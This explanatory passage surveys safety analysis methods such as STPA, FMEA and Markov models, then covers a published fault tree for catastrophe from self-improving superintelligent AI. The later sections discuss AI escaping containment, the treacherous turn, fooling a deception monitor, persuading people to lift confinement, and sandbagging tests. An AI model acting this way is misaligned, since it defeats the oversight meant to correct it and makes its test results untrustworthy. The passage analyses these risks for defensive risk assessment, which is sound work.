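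Loss scenarios can also supply the states of a Markov model. For the false correction, useful states are "reported gap correct", "closing on false data", "stopped by an alarm" and "closer than 3 metres". An engineer who lists only working and failed parts would have no reason to include "closing on false data". If the drones move towards each other at 1 metre per second each, the true gap shrinks from 10 metres to 3 in 3.5 seconds. If a direct distance sensor raises the alarm at a constant rate, after 2 seconds on average, and the drones can stop at once, the probability that the alarm comes too late is e^(−3.5/2), or 17 per cent. As with the driver's ten seconds, the fixed time calls for a semi-Markov model. An ordinary Markov model would treat the 3.5 seconds as the average of a random time and give 36 per cent. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists a study of collisions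 among mobile robots that combines STPA with stochastic Petri nets, a compact notation from which software can generate a Markov model.

### Hazards found with each method

Whether analysts find more hazards with STPA is an empirical question, and the evidence is thin. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. FMEA is failure mode and effects analysis, the method that Winfield and Nembrini used on their robot swarm. It yielded 21 hazards and STPA yielded 22. Together they make 30 different ones:

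| | Only with STPA | With both | Only with FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Hazards that involve interactions between components | 2 | 3 | 0 |

(The paper's own diagram shows 9, 13 and 8. The difference arises because two broad STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards. The second row comes from the paper's percentages.)

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods gave similar results, and they warn against comparing methods by counts alone. The second row is more informative about emergent behaviour. STPA found all five interaction hazards and FMEA found only three. This difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is very small, and a different person carried out each analysis, so the difference may come from the analysts. Eight hazards appeared only with FMEA, which is a good reason to keep using the older method.

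Kim reports in lecture slides that the Japanese space agency tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft, and that the analysis found everything in the existing fault tree as well as further hazards. This is a second-hand summary, so it is weaker evidence than the braking study.

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, applied FMVEA and STPA to a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. With FMVEA they found mostly failures of single components, such as a lost connection. With STPA they found more interaction hazards, such as setting a route while the dock is refusing permission because other ships are leaving. They give no counts. Li also co-wrote the drone comparison, and several of its ratings for FMVEA cite this study, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

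STPA also takes a lot of work. Torkildson and colleagues spent 30 hours just on drawing the control structure of their small boat. The analysts in the air taxi study identified 317 unsafe control actions, so they added a ranking step, described in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, and wrote loss scenarios for only the 110 with the highest priority. Those scenarios still produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. The other 207 unsafe control actions could include some that look minor until a scenario connects them with something else. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, found only 27 unsafe control actions but 129 unsafe scenarios for a fully automated car. Such totals depend on how finely the analysts divide the system, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

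### Where STPA runs out

Torkildson and colleagues point out that the version of STPA they used examines one control action at a time, although some actions are dangerous only in combination. They dealt with this by treating one action as part of the context of another. If every drone in a swarm is identical and has 20 potentially unsafe control actions, two drones have 210 combinations and three have 1,540. Emergent behaviour such as a traffic jam may involve dozens of vehicles. University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, which applies STPA to a fleet of driverless quarry vehicles, leaves open whether the method can deal with emergent behaviour when several systems work together. Analysts can use STPA to identify that a swarm might bunch up, but they need a simulation or an equation to find the number of drones at which it does.

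The rating for learning components is open to debate. Kaloudi and Li object that STPA-SafeSec doesn't account for parts such as neural networks that might hide information. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that many hazards come from events in the system around a model, which analysts can study even if they can't interpret the model. Both points seem right. An analyst could use STPA to ask what happens if TaxiNet reads a straight heading as left, but would need test images to find out that it does so far more often in the dark.

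The control structure also contains only what the analyst has drawn. Van Bossuyt, O'Halloran and Arlitt (2019), in *A method of identifying and analyzing irrational system behavior*, study harm that comes from a neighbouring system and that engineers would dismiss as absurd. In one of their examples, an acetylene tank leaks next to a compressor's air intake, and corrosive gas reaches every machine that runs on compressed air. They propose that engineers model each system as functions connected by flows of material, energy and signals, and then consider which unexpected flows could come in from outside. Software traces how each flow would spread and estimates the probability of the possible failure paths. This makes the search less dependent on what engineers have seen before. They demonstrate the method on a fictional network of autonomous vehicles, so its value in practice is uncertain.

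### Letting a program look for the causes

Another approach is to write a model that a computer can run and let a program search it for the causes of hazards. *Design Time and Run Time Formal Safety Analysis using Executable Models* (Habermaier, 2017) does this with a modelling language based on C#. The engineer describes how the parts behave, which faults they can have and what counts as a hazard. For each set of faults, a model checker explores every possible run to see whether those faults are enough to cause the hazard. The smallest such sets are equivalent to the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, but the engineer doesn't have to draw the tree.

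One of his cases is a height control system for a road tunnel. Overheight lorries must stay in the right lane, and sensors close the tunnel if one appears to be in the left. The analysis found this sequence:

1. Two overheight lorries pass the first light barrier side by side, and the system counts only one.
2. The lorry in the right lane leaves the monitored area first. The count falls to zero and the main sensors switch off.
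3. The slower lorry in the left lane passes them undetected.
4. It takes so long that the last sensor has switched off too, and it hits the tunnel.

Every component works throughout. Habermaier had labelled driving in the wrong lane and driving slowly as faults, so the program returned those two. Without the labels, it would have returned the empty set, meaning that the hazard can occur without any fault, which an ordinary fault tree can't show. The program also tested redesigns. Some removed the problem by no longer counting lorries in the main area, but the problem reappeared when they were combined with an improved final sensor, because that sensor also relied on a count.

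The method is less suited to self-organising systems, which change their own structure while they run. Habermaier's example is a factory cell in which robots drill, insert and tighten parts while carts carry the workpieces between them. If a drill breaks, the cell reassigns the drilling to another robot. A complete analysis before the cell goes into service is impossible, because the number of possible arrangements is typically unlimited and nobody can predict which ones will occur. He therefore checks only a few likely arrangements at design time. At run time, the program analyses each new arrangement before the robots adopt it.

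The analysis then has to be fast, because the cell may be standing still. The number of fault sets doubles with each additional fault. Habermaier reduces it by checking faults that the cell can work around, such as a broken drill, separately from those it cannot. One arrangement of four robots and four carts has 28 faults of the first kind and 17 of the second, which leaves at most 2²⁸ + 2¹⁷ sets to check, or about 270 million, instead of 2⁴⁵, or 35 trillion. The second group took two seconds, but the first still took 4.8 hours and more than ten million checks. A quicker mode forces every fault under consideration to occur as soon as it can. It may overlook dangerous combinations, so the full analysis has to continue after production resumes. Habermaier had not yet applied the run-time approach to a real system.

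The cell cannot work around faults it cannot detect. If a robot picks up the wrong tool and the error goes undetected, the robot damages every workpiece it handles and the cell does not reorganise. A plausible false correction would likewise go undetected in a swarm, because run-time analysis would start from the reported positions, which show two drones exactly 10 metres apart. Before the drones fly, the designer therefore has to include an independent way to measure the gap.

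## A fault tree for catastrophe from self-improving AI

A sensor that directly measures the gap between two drones is a good safeguard because a false position signal does not affect it. Independent safeguards are harder to find for a highly capable AI, which may look for ways around all of them. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for the extreme case, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and then takes control of the world.

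The fault tree models catastrophe from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. There are no failure records for such systems, so the tree's structure comes from published arguments.

### Six conditions

The scenario starts when people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version builds a more intelligent one, a process called takeoff, until one is superintelligent. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a major global catastrophe such as human extinction. That catastrophe is the top event:

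- ASI catastrophe (AND)
  - The ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage (AND)
    - Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
    - Somebody creates a seed AI
    - Containment fails
  - The ASI acts unsafely (AND)
    - People fail to make its goals safe
    - The AI does not make its own goals safe
    - Nothing deters it

Further down, many of the gates are OR gates. A seed AI could have a new design or copy a whole human brain, for example. Takeoff could be hard, meaning too fast for people to intervene, or soft. Barrett and Baum also attach five interventions to the events they could make less likely:

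| Intervention | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Every way of creating a seed AI; creating an ASI without containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Every way in which people fail to make the goals safe |
| Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces | Soft takeoff |
| Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI | Escape from containment |
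| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape from containment |

### One path to the top

Suppose that a project builds an AI that is below human level in most respects but excellent at AI research. One minimal cut set that includes this event has nine members:

- **P:** Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- **S:** A project builds the research specialist.
- **T:** Its software improves too fast for people to intervene.
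- **E:** The resulting ASI escapes its containment.
- **M:** Nobody tries to prove mathematically that its goals are safe.
- **B:** Its developers try to train it towards safe goals during takeoff, but their theory is wrong.
- **O:** Nobody tries any other way to make its goals safe.
- **N:** The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- **D:** Nothing deters it.

With ∧ for "and", the path is

P ∧ S ∧ (T ∧ E) ∧ (M ∧ B ∧ O) ∧ N ∧ D → catastrophe

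The first bracket represents the failure of containment. Barrett and Baum's text joins this bracket's two parts with "or" in one place and "and" in another, but only "and" makes sense, because an ASI that stays contained gains no advantage. The second bracket represents the human failure to make the goals safe, on the assumption that any one of the three kinds of attempt could succeed on its own.

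Preventing any one of the nine events blocks this path. A review board could stop the project (S), confinement or enforcement could prevent the escape (E), and safety research could lead to a proof (M) or a better theory of training (B). Enhancing human abilities would not help, because the takeoff is too fast even for enhanced humans. Stopping this project would leave other paths open, such as one that starts from a copied brain.

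### What the tree shows without numbers

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but their tree exposes assumptions that are easy to miss in prose. For example, they assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an ASI is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who rejects this assumption can delete the second branch, which leaves three conditions instead of six.

The tree also shows where nobody knows the logic. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI improves. They mark the gate that joins these measures "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether one measure would be enough or the AI would need all four. If each measure fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance that this line of defence fails is:

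- If any one measure is enough: 0.1⁴ = 0.0001
- If all four are necessary: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

The choice of gate changes the result by a factor of more than 3,000, so better estimates of the four probabilities would help little until somebody establishes which gate is correct.

Emergent behaviour plays a small part in the tree. One possible origin of a seed AI is a network of AIs that together become generally intelligent. The tree lists this as a basic event, so it does not model how interactions among the AIs would produce general intelligence.

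### Putting in probabilities

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned probabilities to the six conditions. They set three of them to 1 for convenience and based the others on a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They derived these other probabilities, and the weights, from their own interpretation of the two men's arguments.

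| Condition | From Bostrom's arguments | From Goertzel's arguments | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | – |

With these weights, the combined estimate is 0.25. Baum and colleagues caution that they made the estimates with little effort and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Assigning a probability of 1 to somebody creating a seed AI probably makes the result too high. Both experts could also be wrong, and other plausible positions could lead to an estimate almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

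Averaging also has the weakness of treating the three questions as unrelated. Averaging each row with equal weights and then multiplying gives 0.26. If instead one of the two men is right about all three questions, with even odds on which, the answer is the average of 0.51 and 0.10, or 0.31.

### When one cause defeats two safeguards

Suppose that an AI has two safeguards: confinement, which people can lift, and a monitor that looks for signs of deception. Each fails with probability 0.1. The chance that both fail is:

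- If they fail independently: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- If one cause defeats both: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The second case could arise if there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI is persuasive enough to fool the monitor and also talk people into lifting the confinement. As with identical sensors, testing each safeguard separately would not reveal that they fail together, because each fails a tenth of the time in both cases.

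Multiplication is still valid if the second factor is the chance that the second safeguard fails given that the first has failed. This also applies to the six conditions in the tree, but these conditional probabilities are harder to estimate. An AI with unsafe goals may have more reason to escape. Suppose that half of all seed AIs end up with unsafe goals, and that these escape with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the rest. Half of all seed AIs then escape, so multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true chance that a seed AI has unsafe goals and escapes is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

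The nine-event path contains another dependence. Training an AI during takeoff takes time, so if the takeoff is too fast (T), the training fails whether or not the theory is right. T therefore weakens both branches of the tree. Barrett and Baum recognise that the date a seed AI is built also affects both branches. A seed AI built earlier might take off more slowly and be easier to contain, but its developers would have had less time to make its goals safe.

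### Safeguards that change the AI's behaviour

Unlike a valve, an AI might behave better because an inspector is watching. In one version of this, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a weak AI realises that people would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew its real goals, so it cooperates until it is strong enough to take control. A monitor's record against the weak AI would then provide little evidence of how well the monitor will perform against the strong one.

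Goertzel thinks that an AI with undesirable goals would probably reveal them before it learned to hide them, since keeping up lies is difficult. Baum and colleagues call this the sordid stumble and give it a weight of 0.9, partly because AIs could already recognise faces in 2017 but were nowhere near able to outwit people. That is a weak reason, because skill at recognising faces is little evidence of skill at deception. A clean test record is reassuring if Goertzel is right, but not if Bostrom is.

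Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Baum and colleagues point out that strong confinement makes escape less likely but may keep the AI from learning human values, because it has less contact with people. In Goertzel's figures, the first two conditions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.2. If stronger confinement halves the first probability but doubles the second, the product is still 0.2, so the confinement does not lower the overall risk. Giving the confined AI a large collection of human decisions and ethical arguments might reduce this side effect.

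### Loops, repeats and races

The fault tree reduces recursive self-improvement, which is a feedback loop, to a few single events. If the first version of an AI escapes with probability 0.001 and this probability doubles with each new version, the chance of an escape is 3 per cent over the first five versions but 72 per cent over ten. A Markov model with one state per version could represent this increase, but nobody has data for the transition probabilities.

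The tree also covers only one AI. If each of 50 projects independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 39 per cent. Baum and colleagues leave the case of several ASIs to future research.

The order of events matters as well. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) describes the risk as a race, because safety measures have to be ready before an ASI is. An AND gate ignores this order. In a simple Markov model where ASI takes 20 years on average, safety measures take 10, and both arrive at constant rates, ASI comes first with probability one third.

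### The case for an explicit model

Barrett and Baum accept that the model is wrong, as all models are, and expect it to change as the field matures. They argue that established methods can be applied to ASI despite its newness because the pathways to an ASI catastrophe, like those to other technological disasters, consist of events and of interactions between people and machines. Baum and colleagues add that detailed models generally produce more reliable overall estimates.

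The best argument for the tree is that decisions about AI projects depend on some model of the risk anyway, even if nobody writes it down. A critic can point to a particular gate in the tree and object that two events below it share a cause, which is harder to do with somebody's overall impression that a catastrophe is unlikely.

The argument for the numbers is weaker. Baum argues in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that quantifying a risk is important only if the result affects a decision. A measure with no disadvantages is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Numbers would matter in deciding whether to use strong confinement, because it may reduce one danger and increase another.

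### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment is the standard way to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft. It often combines fault trees with event trees, which start from one event and branch forward to its possible outcomes. In 2025, two groups proposed versions of probabilistic risk assessment for AI.

In the method from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), assessors first systematically list the AI's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They use the list to find hazards and trace how each could harm society. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, record their evidence and assumptions, and enter everything in a workbook that produces a report card.

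The group doubts that ordinary fault trees are sufficient for AI. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI may find ways to fail that nobody included in the tree. Broad bands are sensible when data are poor, but they do not solve the problem of shared causes. The error in the two-safeguard example is a factor of ten, which is enough to move a result by a whole band if each band covers one order of magnitude.

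Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, consider that approach systematic but warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own method, developed at the organisation SaferAI, has six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each one down into measurable quantities. For a cyberattack, these are the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage.
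3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different scores.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

Small changes compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If AI raises the four quantities in a cyberattack by 25, 20, 50 and 10 per cent, the expected damage rises to about 2.5 times its previous level.

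Murray and colleagues did the final calculation in a Bayesian network because fault trees are worse at handling feedback and shared causes. They rejected Markov models because these need many states and rates that analysts can rarely observe. Their network can include a shared cause such as an attacker's skill, but, like the basic networks for the drones, it cannot represent feedback. They also left out some known dependencies, such as that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers.

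A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose for seven of them. Language models simulating experts produced these estimates, and their ranges were often too narrow, so the two decreases may be partly an artefact.

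Nine human experts also estimated one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The largest gap between the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk was more than tenfold. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

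Estimating the risk from an ASI would be harder still. For cybercrime, past incidents provide a baseline, and the attackers do not take the benchmark tests themselves. An AI that is itself the source of danger may deliberately do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe sandbagging as a possible common cause of underestimation in all their risk models, and expect its probability would outweigh every other input if included. For example, suppose tests imply expected damage of $1 million a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI is sandbagging and the true figure is $100 million. The expected damage is then about $6 million a year, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility of sandbagging.
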